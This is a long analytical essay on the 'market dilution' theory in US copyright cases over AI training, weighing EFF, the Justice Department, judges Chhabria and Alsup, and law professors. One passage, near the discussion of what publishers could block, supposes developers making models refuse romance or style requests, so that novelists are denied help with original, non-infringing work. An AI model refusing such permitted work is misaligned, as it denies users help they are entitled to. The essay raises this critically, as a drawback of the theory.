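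They did this with 24 models trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. As the training sets grew, the largest change from any single omission shrank, whether the researchers left out one image, every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. In a test with simple black-and-white images, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed exactly the same whichever item the researchers removed.

The study supports EFF's premise, at least for images, that single items matter less in large training sets. It doesn't support the conclusion about infringement, which depends on whether an output is substantially similar to someone's protected expression. Dai and Gifford didn't test for that. They did find that as training sets grew, a generated picture was more likely to remain closest to the same training image even after they had removed that image's influence, so an output can evidently still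 strongly resemble a work that no longer affects it.

Earlier findings also show that a large training set doesn't by itself prevent copying. Gizmodo reported that when researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion a caption from its training data, a scraped archive of several terabytes, it produced the matching picture with a little digital noise. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), a paper on tracing the sources of generated images, cites work from 2022 which found that diffusion models often memorise training images and "regurgitate" them.

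For text, the tests on Llama in *Kadrey* would have given EFF better evidence. The music publishers' claim that Claude reproduced their lyrics supports the opposite conclusion. If it did, that may be because popular lyrics appear on so many websites. EFF is probably right that most outputs don't infringe, but the dilution theory is about those outputs. The rarity of copying therefore weakens the claim of direct substitution but not the dilution claim.

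### Cameras, player pianos and videotape

EFF compares the fear of dilution to earlier false alarms about new technology. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would ruin music. In the 1980s, film companies compared the videotape recorder to the Boston Strangler, a serial killer, but the industry later profited from video rentals. Portrait painters had once feared the camera, which could take thousands of pictures in the time they needed to paint one. "None of these things happened", EFF writes of the predicted disasters. Photography instead revived portraiture and led to photojournalism.

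An obvious reply is that a language model's developer copies novels to build something that can write novels, whereas none of the machines EFF cites both copied works and produced new ones that competed with them. Cameras took customers from portrait painters, but nobody built a camera by copying paintings, so the painters had no complaint that anyone had used their work. Videotape recorders did copy films and programmes, but people watched those copies, and nobody used a Betamax to produce a new detective series that competed with *Kojak*.

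Sousa's example is also awkward for EFF because piano rolls and records reproduced composers' actual music. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that a piano roll was not a copy under the law of the time, and Congress responded the next year by giving composers a right to royalties. That response fits EFF's view that Congress should deal with new technology. But because composers got this new protection, the fact that music survived the machines hardly shows that Sousa had nothing to worry about.

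The comparison is still useful as evidence about forecasting. People whose income depends on an old technology tend to overestimate the damage a new one will do, and judges have reason to discount predictions of ruin from film studios and record companies. EFF's main example is portrait painters, who it claims benefited from photography.

That claim goes back largely to Hans Rooseboom, a historian of photography who studied Dutch painters. EFF cites an article about his work, which PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022) summarises. Rooseboom found only one report of a painter displaced by photography, an 1874 account of a man on "the edge of poverty". Its writer blamed the size of the man's family as well as the camera. Other artists took up photography as a sideline or sold photographs of their paintings. In 1910 the painter Jan Veth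 had more portrait commissions than he could finish, but photography was seventy years old by then, so his success isn't evidence of how painters fared in its first decades.

The evidence is thin. In an essay on AI and photography, the writer John Menick quotes Rooseboom's admission that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned. Menick also reports Rooseboom's finding that portrait miniatures were already declining in the Netherlands before photography arrived.

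In Britain, the trade in miniatures, tiny painted portraits that people gave to lovers or carried to war, seems to have collapsed after photography arrived. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, notes that the Royal Academy's exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign included more than two hundred miniatures by some thirty artists. The Royal Miniature Society's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* says that they were rare there by the late 1850s and that the speed of the decline surprised many people. Some miniaturists became photographers as early as 1841, two years after the invention of the daguerreotype, the first widely used kind of photograph. Fine Books & Collections' *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* makes a stronger claim than Rooseboom would, that most portrait painters ended up colouring photographs by hand. Miniatures came back into fashion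 in the 1890s, but that was half a century too late to help the painters who had lost their trade.

In 1846 a critic in The Spectator's *Photographic Miniatures* predicted that photography would never supersede "portrait-painting of the highest class". He was right about the best painters, and the losses fell mostly on those who sold ordinary portraits. Judge Chhabria expects AI to have a similar effect, threatening the typical genre writer's sales but not Agatha Christie's.

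EFF therefore overstates its case when it writes that none of the feared harm occurred. Its argument would be stronger if it admitted the miniaturists' losses, because hardly anyone now thinks the law should have restricted the camera to prevent them. People can lose their living to a better or cheaper product without having a legal claim. Novelists may be in a different position because developers copied their books.

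### The 2025 objections, and what has changed

EFF wrote its first criticism of dilution within weeks of the Copyright Office's draft, before any court had ruled on the theory. EFF found four faults in it:

- The Office confused the training of a model with what people later produce with it.
- No relevant precedent supported the theory, which had "never been endorsed by any court".
- It relied on speculation that readers treat books in the same genre as interchangeable, regardless of quality, so that fans of the *Bridgerton* novels would settle for any romance.
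- Even if original competing works did reduce an author's sales, that wasn't the type of harm that weighs against fair use.

The statement about courts became out of date in June 2025, when Judge Chhabria endorsed dilution in *Kadrey*. EFF's later briefs don't answer his argument, the most detailed a judge has made for the theory. The *Concord* brief still calls the theory "novel", and it cites *Kadrey* for the judge's refusal to count lost licensing fees without mentioning that he accepted dilution in the same opinion. The *Mosaic* brief cites him only on other points. Neither brief mentions that Judge Alsup rejected dilution, which would have helped EFF's case. Judge Lee will know about both rulings anyway, since the publishers' motion quotes Judge Chhabria on dilution.

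EFF's charge that the theory is speculative is also weaker than it was. In May 2025 the Copyright Office supported the theory with little more than a hypothetical about romance novels. Music publishers have since given Judge Lee streaming estimates and a count of users' requests for lyrics. In August 2026 EFF was still writing of an "imagined flood." The flood of uploads is real, but nobody has yet shown how much income it has cost any author or songwriter.

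In its 2026 briefs, EFF mainly argues that loss from market dilution doesn't count as copyright harm, an objection that no sales figures could refute. EFF has also become more willing to take the developers' side. In April 2025 it argued in a *Kadrey* brief that Meta's use of pirated datasets didn't rule out fair use, but it took no position on whether Meta's use was fair, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EFF files amicus brief v. Kadrey partial summary judgment motion* (2025). A year later it asked Judge Lee to grant Anthropic's motion for summary judgment, and in August it asked Judge Breyer to do the same for Databricks and Mosaic.

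## Others who reject the theory: Judge Alsup, the Justice Department and copyright scholars

Judge Alsup rejected the market dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic* two days before Judge Chhabria accepted it. A group of authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. They conceded that Claude had not given the public exact copies or infringing imitations of their books. But they argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, such as other summaries of the same events and other compelling fiction.

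In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup assumed that the explosion of competing works would happen, because Anthropic had asked him to rule without a trial and he therefore had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favour. He still decided the fourth factor for Anthropic, writing that the training copies would not displace demand for the authors' books, "or not in the way that counts under the Copyright Act".

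Judge Alsup rejected the theory even though he assumed the dilution the authors alleged, so no sales figures could have changed that result. Judge Chhabria had accepted the theory but found no evidence for it. Judge Alsup's rejection isn't dicta, because if he had counted dilution, he could hardly have found on those assumed facts that the fourth factor favoured Anthropic.

Judge Alsup addressed dilution in a single paragraph. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". Citing the *Sega* case, he added that the purpose of copyright law is to encourage original work, "not to protect authors against competition". He accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books as strong examples of writing. That difference from *Sega* led Judge Chhabria to set the case aside, but Judge Alsup didn't explain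 why it didn't matter.

Judge Alsup's objection to dilution is about the kind of loss rather than its size, because he did count small losses that add up when they were lost sales of the books themselves. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books for a permanent library, and it argued that the effect of one unbought book was too small to consider. Judge Alsup replied that a court must ask what would happen if the law condoned such conduct. He found that the pirated copies displaced demand "copy for copy" and that the fourth factor weighed against Anthropic for the library.

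### Schoolchildren and language models

Judge Chhabria replied in his ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets "a single individual" generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He called the analogy "inapt" and said it was no excuse for "blowing off the most important factor" in fair use.

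Rightsholders agreed with him. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison absurd, because AI works at such speed and scale and can memorise and regurgitate works. The point about regurgitation doesn't fit the case, since the authors had conceded that no infringing copies reached the public. The Alliance also argues that unauthorised training copies harm a work's value whatever the model later produces. But every fair use dispute begins with an unauthorised copy, so this argument would count against every defendant.

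Judge Chhabria is right about the facts. A teacher's thirty pupils might include one future novelist, who will need years to learn to write well and perhaps another year for each book. One person with a language model could produce thirty books in a week, even if few of them were good.

But this doesn't quite answer Judge Alsup, who had already assumed an explosion of competing works. He thought copyright law wasn't concerned with that kind of competition, whether the works came from people taught in a classroom or from a machine, so a larger number of works doesn't affect his objection. Judge Chhabria's argument about incentives is a better answer.

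Judge Alsup's comparison is right about what the author loses. A novelist loses the same thing whether a reader leaves her for a book by a former pupil of the local school or for a machine-written mystery, and in both cases the reader receives none of her sentences.

But Judge Alsup's comparison leaves out the copying. His treatment of the first factor has the same gap. There, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarises it, he likened training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books. A child who reads a library book makes no copy, so nobody needs a fair use defence. If a school photocopied whole novels for its writing class, a judge would probably ask how many copies the school would otherwise have bought, not how many mysteries the pupils later wrote. This photocopying example supports Judge Alsup better than his own comparison does. Still, Judge Chhabria's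 point applies here, because judges may never have asked about the pupils' later writing only because thirty pupils can't do a novelist much damage.

### The Justice Department's two objections

The federal government filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September 2026. A federal statute allows the Attorney General to send lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a case to which the government isn't a party. Sag describes such a statement as the government's equivalent of an amicus brief, but one it can file without permission. He adds that the government uses this power sparingly and that Judge Stein is free to ignore the statement.

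Lowenstein Sandler thinks this was the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. It came three days before summary judgment motions were due. Albanese (2026) points out in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the Department's position also threatens two newer suits by book publishers against Google and Meta, in which dilution is a central claim.

The Department called Judge Chhabria's view of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) summarises its two objections:

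- **Outputs are a separate use.** Following *Warhol*'s use-by-use method, the Department argues that training a model is one use and generating text with it is another, so harm from the text is irrelevant to whether the training was fair.
- **Sharing a genre isn't harm "in the relevant sense".** A new article may compete with an old one, but if the two aren't substantially similar, the Department says, the competition doesn't count under the fourth factor.

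Either objection would defeat the dilution theory, but the claim about separate uses goes much further. Taken strictly, it would stop a court from considering even a model's infringing outputs when judging the training, so a novelist whose books the model reproduced would have to sue over those copies instead. The objection about genre excludes only outputs that copy nothing protected by copyright. EFF makes both arguments, though its main one, about which markets belong to a copyright owner, is closer to the objection about genre.

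IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) notes that the Department limited its argument to training. The Department left open whether developers may lawfully acquire and store the works, and whether outputs that reproduce protected expression infringe.

The Department gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. It suggested that under Judge Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published, because her books competed with his. It also quoted Judge Alsup's remark that making authors pay each time they draw on a book to write something new would be "unthinkable".

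Didion is a better example than the schoolchildren because she copied whole Hemingway stories by typing them out. But the Department exaggerates what the dilution theory would have meant for her. Her later books would only be evidence about whether the typing was fair use. At worst, she would have infringed when she typed the stories, and she would have owed nothing extra for each book she wrote. Even infringement is unlikely, because one writer's books could hardly have damaged the market for Hemingway's.

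### National security and competitiveness

The Department also argued that a ruling against developers would harm the country. It wrote that "effective integration of AI will be critical for U.S. national security capabilities", according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld. It predicted that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, which would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It warned that American developers would lose ground to rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property.

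These arguments would apply equally to any rule that made training expensive, including one based on lost licensing fees, so they don't show that losses from dilution fall outside copyright. EFF's argument depends only on what a copyright covers, and would be just as strong if AI had no military use and no foreign company were developing it.

The Department's argument also relies on a prediction about how developers would respond if they lost in court. Judge Chhabria had already dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI would find a way to pay copyright owners.

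Judges can still consider the public interest, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle*. The Department's examples of ordinary uses fit that ruling better than its national security argument does. It said that language models can help writers and researchers, and can help independent publishers compete with established ones. It also noted that New York Times writers reportedly use AI to plan and edit articles. Sag would be surprised if a court openly relied on national security to interpret the fair use statute, though he thinks the argument may influence judges "below the surface".

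### The news publishers' response

On 28 September, the New York Times, the Daily News, The Intercept and other news publishers filed a 21-page response asking Judge Stein to give the Justice Department's statement no weight, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). They said the Department had ignored both the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office.

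The complaint about evidence has some force against the Department's conclusion that training is fair use, because the Department acknowledged that fair use depends on the facts of each case. It has less force against the claim that dilution never counts, because that is a question of law.

In a footnote, the Department dismissed the Copyright Office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare" and said that judges owe it no deference under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 ruling in which the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves. By the same standard, Judge Stein owes no deference to the Department's reading either. The Department also seems not to have settled the matter within the government before it filed. Fischer and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that the filing took key agencies by surprise.

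### Edward Lee's constitutional argument

The Department cited an essay by Edward Lee for the point that a genre is "an uncopyrightable idea or method of expression". Lee teaches law at Santa Clara University and runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He goes further and argues that the Constitution forbids courts to adopt the dilution theory.

The Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in "their respective writings". Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argues that a genre is not a writing, so an author can't claim harm from other people's non-infringing novels. A supporter of dilution could reply that the theory gives the harbour pilot novelist no rights in anyone else's mystery, and affects only whether a developer may copy her own six books, which are her writings.

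Lee's free speech argument is harder to answer. The Supreme Court has upheld copyright laws against First Amendment challenges partly because fair use and the idea-expression distinction leave room for other speakers. Lee argues that accepting the dilution theory would alter both limits, and that courts would therefore have to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions on speech survive. He expects the theory to make the AI tools themselves illegal, which would deprive people of a means of creating lawful works. He compares this to treating a true statement as defamation because someone used AI to write it.

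Judge Chhabria thinks dilution has always counted as harm, in which case he didn't alter those limits. If he is wrong, Lee has a stronger case for strict scrutiny. Lee also says that speculation about harm can't justify restricting speech, and he points out that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had only speculation. Authors with good sales data could overcome that objection.

He is less convincing when he calls the theory viewpoint discrimination. In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New Paper* (2026), which summarises the essay, he writes that dilution targets "people who believe in and use AI". But using a tool isn't a viewpoint, and a court applying the theory would count an AI-written mystery story against the developer regardless of the opinions in the story.

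Lee also objects that dilution comes from trademark law, where Congress added federal protection for famous brands in 1995. He calls the copyright version "a species of mutant copyright law", a phrase borrowed from Justice Antonin Scalia. This is largely an objection to the name, since trademark dilution protects famous brands, whereas Judge Chhabria expected AI to harm famous authors least. Still, Lee can fairly point out that Congress made the change in trademark law.

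Like the Department, Lee invokes the national interest, reminding senators that China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. He used the point mainly to urge judges to decide no more than they must. He also criticised Judge Alsup for going further than he had to by suggesting that copying pirated books can never be fair use, whatever the purpose.

### Where Matthew Sag disagrees with the Department

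Sag supports most of the Department's filing. For more than a decade he has argued that copying is generally fair when it doesn't communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, a principle he calls non-expressive use. Search engines and plagiarism detectors copy whole works in this way, and he thinks most AI training does too.

But he finds the Department "a little bit too categorical" in separating training from output. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories closely copying J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. It would be "extraordinarily artificial", he writes, to say that those stories reveal nothing about the copying that made them possible. He would analyse training and output as distinct uses, but would consider how a developer handles outputs when judging whether its training was fair. Lee similarly told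 the Senate that training a model that routinely infringes might not be fair use.

With this concession, infringing outputs can count against training, so a critic of dilution can't dismiss competing mysteries merely by saying that outputs are a separate use. Sag has to rely on the other objection, that copyright protects expression and not markets, and he has since allowed an exception to that as well in his October brief.

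### The professors in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

A year before the Department's filing, Lee and Sag had joined three other law professors in supporting ROSS Intelligence. ROSS used headnotes for training, which are case summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw, but its search engine never displayed them.

In *Brief of Copyright Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*, Tushnet (2025) argued that the trial judge had examined the wrong market. The judge had asked whether ROSS would compete with Westlaw as a research service, but the professors said he should have asked whether it would reduce demand for Westlaw's headnotes. They argued that it couldn't, because ROSS never supplied the text of the headnotes. Westlaw might lose customers, but those customers would be using ROSS to get the law itself, which nobody owns.

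The professors' distinction between Westlaw and its headnotes is hard to apply to novels, because a novelist sells the copyrighted work itself, while Thomson Reuters sells a research service of which the copyrighted summaries are only a part. Their broader principle is that a loss counts only if the rival product supplies protected expression. This would still defeat a novelist's dilution claim, but it is easier to accept for ROSS, whose users wanted judges' words that anyone may copy, than for a model that supplies new fiction to fiction readers.

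Tushnet and her colleagues also argued that the reasoning in *Sega* isn't limited to computer code. Courts have allowed companies and libraries to copy books for search tools, and student essays for plagiarism detection, without asking whether the ideas inside could be reached another way. Those cases are a good answer to the claim that training can't be transformative because the works aren't software, but they don't settle the question of market harm, because none of those tools produced books or essays. The professors cited Judge Chhabria's ruling where it helped ROSS, on transformative training and lost licensing fees, but didn't answer his argument for dilution.

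ROSS lost the appeal. Fifteen other professors, led by Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), had sided with Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*. The Copyright Office quoted Robert Brauneis on why training differs from human learning. Law professors had also split in *Kadrey*.

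## Whether the theory would give publishers control over styles and genres

EFF has repeatedly illustrated market dilution with *Bridgerton*, Julia Quinn's series of romances about an aristocratic English family in the early nineteenth century. It first used the example in May 2025, in a criticism of the Copyright Office that Techdirt reposted as *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs*. In the example, a developer trains a model on a *Bridgerton* novel and millions of other works, somebody else uses the model to write romances, and Quinn's fans buy those instead of hers. In the *Mosaic* brief, EFF concludes that Quinn has "no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books" from going on sale, and no right to compensation if her sales fall. Kang reports that EFF has repeated the example in the OpenAI litigation.

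Judge Chhabria wouldn't let Quinn stop the books either, but he would let her sue the developer for copying her novels and would count her lost sales against its fair use defence. Whether this would amount to the veto EFF fears depends on who the rival is and what, if anything, somebody copied.

### Four rivals of one novelist

Suppose each of these rivals costs Quinn the same number of sales, and none of them gives readers any of her protected expression.

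| Rival | Unlicensed copying of Quinn's novels | Could dilution lead to liability? | Whose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer who has read the novels | None | No | Nobody's |
| A writer using a model trained on unlicensed copies | Yes, for training | Yes | The developer's |
| A writer using a model trained only on licensed or public-domain text | None | No | Nobody's |
| A firm that scanned the novels for a search index | Yes, for the index | Probably not | Nobody's, unless the firm did some other harm |

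The writer who has only read Quinn's novels has not copied them, so she could write forty romances that all open at a ball in 1813, and outsell Quinn, without owing her anything.

A rival who uses a model built from unlicensed copies is just as safe, provided her own book copies nothing protected, but the developer is at risk. EFF objects that this makes a toolmaker responsible for what its customers do, which courts handle under separate rules on secondary liability. It cites *Cox v. Sony Music*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. But that decision concerns responsibility for other people's infringement, and Quinn would be suing over the developer's own copying. EFF's objection is stronger if it is only that the developer's defence would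 depend on what strangers chose to write.

A model trained only on licensed or public-domain text is awkward for both sides. Suppose its developer used Jane Austen's novels and several thousand modern romances whose owners had agreed. If the model filled online shops with stories about dukes, Quinn might lose as many readers as she would to a model trained on her own books, but she would have no claim. Supporters of the theory can cite this as proof that she doesn't control the genre, while critics can respond that the theory doesn't reliably protect the incentive to write, since her income would fall just as far.

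Such a model may be hard to build well. *Market Dilution*, which defends Judge Chhabria in a student law review, quotes OpenAI's evidence to a House of Lords committee that training only on public-domain books wouldn't produce systems that "meet the needs of today's citizens". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, and its statement doesn't cover models trained on licensed books. If OpenAI is right, anyone who wants a good general-purpose model needs modern works, and therefore either permission or fair use.

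The search firm needs fair use too, because it copied the novels whole. Its index could also reduce Quinn's sales, since a reader who searches for dukes and wallflowers may discover another author. The Copyright Office argues that the statute covers "any 'effect'" on the market, which, taken literally, would include that loss. Judge Chhabria's version of the theory probably wouldn't, because he was concerned with tools that add new works to the market, and an index only helps people find existing ones, including Quinn's.

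Search firms can still lose on other grounds. ROSS lost its appeal even though its search engine generated no new text. According to R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), the court called ROSS's use of material derived from Westlaw's headnotes "minimally transformative, at best" and found that ROSS had harmed Thomson Reuters, whose service it competed with. A search engine that generates its own answers would be closer to a language model. In the *Concord* brief, the Electronic Frontier Foundation complains that some of the publishers' allies already want to stop AI summaries from competing with their content.

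### What a publisher could block

EFF exaggerates when it says the theory would give publishers a veto over "any expression that might conceivably compete". The theory doesn't apply to someone who writes without AI, or to a developer that didn't train its model on the publisher's books.

It would, however, give copyright owners some power over AI tools that write in their genre. How much depends on how many owners refuse to license their work. If Quinn's publisher refuses to license *Bridgerton*, a developer can train on other romances, and its model will probably write about dukes nearly as well. But if the owners of most modern romances refuse, or the developer can't find them, its model may write poor romances or none. Owners would therefore have to act collectively to veto a genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation put the danger more carefully in the *Concord* brief, which warned of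 a veto held by "the relatively few copyright-holders with the practical means" to offer licences.

A single owner might have more control over a style than over a genre. A model trained on every romance except Quinn's would know the conventions of the genre, but it might not write much like her unless it learned her style from excerpts, reviews and imitators. Her refusal alone could then keep the model from imitating her well. A human writer could still imitate her freely, since copyright protects neither her style nor the genre. EFF could emphasize this point more than it does, because control over one author's style doesn't require thousands of owners to act together.

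Developers might also restrict their products before any court ruled against them. Under the dilution theory, Quinn's loss comes from romances that people write with the model, so the easiest precaution could be to refuse requests for romances, or for prose in a living author's style. A novelist could then be refused help with an original romance even though her book would infringe nothing. Such refusals are probably the closest the theory would come to the veto that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) fears. EFF says in a footnote that guardrails meant to prevent lawsuits may already be blocking fair uses.

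How much control publishers would gain also depends on the remedy. An award of money alone would compensate a copyright owner for past copying. To forbid further use of her work, she would need an injunction, which the music publishers are seeking against Anthropic. The law professors Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, object that an injunction based on dilution would stop people from using Claude to write any lyrics, including lyrics that copy nothing.

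### Control over copying or control over genre

Supporters reply that an author who wins a dilution case controls only the copying of her own books. *Market Dilution* adds that the theory doesn't protect authors as a class, because each one has to show harm to her own market.

An example from outside copyright helps their case. Suppose a man breaks into a bakery every night, bakes bread in its ovens and sells it across the street. The baker has no right to be free of competition, but it would still be reasonable to make the intruder pay for the customers she lost, because he used her ovens to win them.

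But breaking into a bakery is wrong whether or not the intruder sells any bread, whereas copying a novel to train a model is unlawful only if it isn't fair use. Under the dilution theory, competition from the romances the model generates counts against fair use. Critics can say that the theory uses lawful competition to turn otherwise fair copying into infringement.

Suppose two developers copy the same *Bridgerton* novels by Julia Quinn and build identical models. One sells its model as a tool for writing romances. The other blocks everything except crime stories, which Quinn's readers don't want. Quinn would have a dilution claim against the first developer and almost none against the second, although both copied the same expression. Her claim would depend on the genre of the new books, and she doesn't own that genre. *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*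 (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) quotes a passage in which Judge Chhabria made a similar point, writing that outputs "on the same topics or in the same genres" could take sales from the books in the training data.

Lee and Tushnet make this objection in constitutional terms, arguing that dilution discriminates by content because it counts new works only if they belong to the same category as the plaintiff's. They also cite a 1958 Supreme Court case in which California had denied a tax exemption to veterans who wouldn't sign a loyalty oath. The Court said that denying people an exemption because of their speech is "in effect to penalize them for such speech". Lee and Tushnet see the denial of fair use in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the veterans lost money over their own speech, while an AI developer would lose its defence over books that other people wrote, and only after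 copying someone's work. But the case supports the point that a law can burden speech without forbidding it.

Supporters can answer that the fourth fair use factor concerns markets, and that a market consists of whatever buyers accept as alternatives. If romance readers treat two books as alternatives, a judge who ignores genre ignores how people shop. This makes genre useful evidence of lost sales, but supporters would still have to explain why copyright should count sales lost because of features that anyone may use.

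The dilution theory makes unprotected features such as style and genre legally relevant, as its critics say, but only against someone who has copied, as its supporters point out. This would give copyright owners far less than ownership of a genre, but more than earlier fair use rulings gave them.

Some defenders also blur the distinction they rely on. *Market Dilution* states that each time a model takes in a work of a particular style, it "becomes better at crowding out that style". The article ends by urging courts to recognise dilution "as a form of copyright infringement", whereas Judge Chhabria treated it only as evidence against a defence. If courts adopted the article's wording, EFF's warning would be much closer to the truth.

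### Where the theory would stop

The Authors Alliance told Judge Stein that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", according to Kang. Rightsholders say that older technologies would be safe, or at least that the cases about them are different. The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that the rulings on Google's book search, image search, Android and reverse engineering are all distinguishable from cases about AI training.

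Judge Chhabria's opinion contains two fairly firm limits. The first is that someone who has copied nothing can't be liable, however many sales she takes. The second comes from how he distinguished Accolade's reverse engineering, where he relied on the fact that its games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code. On that reasoning, Accolade would be safe even if it had released six thousand games instead of six. An ordinary search index would probably be safe too, since including *Bridgerton* in an index doesn't help anyone write better romances.

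Writing courses are harder to exclude. Suppose a teacher scans the whole series for an online course with 200,000 students. Even without the dilution theory, Quinn could complain that the students hadn't bought the books. But if she also wanted to count sales lost to romances the students later published, neither of the firm limits would stop her, because the course copied her novels and the students learned from her expression.

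*Market Dilution* answers that teaching helps children express their own ideas, whereas training lets a model "regurgitate others' ideas". This distinction is weak in copyright law, because anyone may repeat another author's ideas. Scale and speed are stronger distinctions, but both are matters of degree.

Judge Chhabria doubted that dilution in an ordinary case would be "significant enough to matter", but he gave no figure. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) predicts that judges would have to decide between experts on how many competing works count, how similar they must be and over what period. A count of titles would be a poor guide to dilution. *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as fan fiction about the *Twilight* novels and became one of the best-selling novels of its decade. It may well have taken more readers from other romance novelists than thousands of unread machine-written books.

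The rule about widespread conduct makes scale even less dependable, because neither a small developer nor a fan fiction writer who later turns professional can rely entirely on being small. Judge Chhabria's point that each human writer adds only one work at a time is an argument about speed.

Slater and Sinnreich describe earlier floods of new work that copyright law did nothing to prevent. Slater has worked for both EFF and Google, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the examples are useful. In fifteenth-century Venice, a Dominican friar complained that printing was filling the market with cheap, indecent books. The American musicians' union later feared that drum machines and synthesizers would replace its members. Will Page, formerly Spotify's chief economist, estimates that more music now comes out in a day than came out in all of 1989, largely because recording and distribution have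 become cheap.

Nobody thinks the makers of recording software owe songwriters for the huge increase in music it made possible. Judge Chhabria could explain this by noting that they didn't copy songs to build their products. The theory requires both copying and a large increase in output, so it wouldn't apply to most creative tools. But this doesn't settle how large the increase must be when a toolmaker has copied something.

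Using speed to limit the theory raises another problem. A novelist might spend a year on a romance and use a model only to tighten the dialogue. If one of Quinn's readers buys that book instead of hers, a court would have to decide whether the sale counts toward market dilution. Lee and Tushnet object that Judge Chhabria divided human authors into those who create "the old-fashioned way" and those who prompt a model, and this novelist does both. Counting the sale would make speed a weak limit, while excluding it would mean that experts have to sort thousands of titles by how much of the writing a model did.

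The limit based on type of work sounds the most reassuring, since Judge Chhabria expected many authors to lose little. Quinn is probably one of them, because her fans look for her by name. In the post that Techdirt republished, EFF itself doubts that they would give up "a bestselling author they know and love" for a random romance. A dilution claim in EFF's own example would therefore probably fail for lack of evidence, even before a judge who accepted the theory.

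A romance novelist whom few readers know by name would be a better test. Kang reports that in the OpenAI case, creative workers' unions have quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that as the company's models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more about "us substituting for them on Amazon". But if readers don't much mind who wrote a romance, these authors' sales must depend heavily on conventions that all romance writers share. Limiting the theory to the most exposed kinds of work would reduce the number of claims but leave the ones EFF has most reason to worry about.

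The burden of proof may restrain the theory more than any of these limits. According to Mass Law Blog, *Kadrey* requires an author to show, among other things, that the model's competitive advantage came from her expression and not from public-domain material. The blog calls the required proof "nothing short of monumental". In April 2026 Lee and Tushnet told Judge Lee that if she rejected a fair use defence because of dilution, she would be the first federal judge to do so. Nobody therefore knows how strictly courts would apply the standard, and developers have to decide which books to copy and which requests to refuse before courts settle it.

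## Whether harm from outputs can be charged to the training copy

A developer may copy a novelist's mysteries years before someone uses the finished model to write a competing one, and that person usually has no connection to the developer or the novelist. The dilution theory still counts the novelist's lost sales against the developer. To apply the theory, a court must first accept that the model's outputs are relevant to judging the training. It must then separate the losses that the copying caused from those that AI would have caused without it.

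### The separate-use argument

EFF and the Justice Department say a court should ignore the outputs. They rely on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court examined a single magazine licence and declined to decide whether Warhol had infringed by making his pictures of Prince. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge has to assess only the particular use the owner objects to.

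On this argument, a developer's copying of a novel for training is a separate act from a customer's later request that the model write a mystery. The novelist can sue over the mystery if it infringes, but critics of dilution say that if it doesn't, she shouldn't gain a claim by suing over the training instead. This has some appeal, because it holds people responsible only for their own acts, and a developer can't know what customers will ask the model to write.

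One argument for charging harm from outputs to the training copy is that developers copied the novels so that the model could generate text. Section 107 requires courts to consider both the purpose of a use and its effect, and judges have often taken into account what the copying led to. Judge Reinhardt considered the games that Accolade went on to sell, and Judge Leval considered the snippets that Google showed its users. In both cases the later product helped the copier win.

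Developers want courts to consider a model's useful outputs when judging the training copy. The chemists, newsrooms and blind users in EFF's *Mosaic* brief benefit from a model's outputs and never see a training copy. If those outputs count in the developer's favour, it is hard to see why a court must ignore AI-generated mystery novels that compete with human-written ones.

EFF could answer that a judge may consider outputs under the first factor, to learn what the training was for, without holding the developer responsible under the fourth for every sale those outputs divert. That position is coherent, but EFF would need a reason to read the fourth factor more narrowly than the first. *Warhol* can't provide one because the fourth factor wasn't before the Court.

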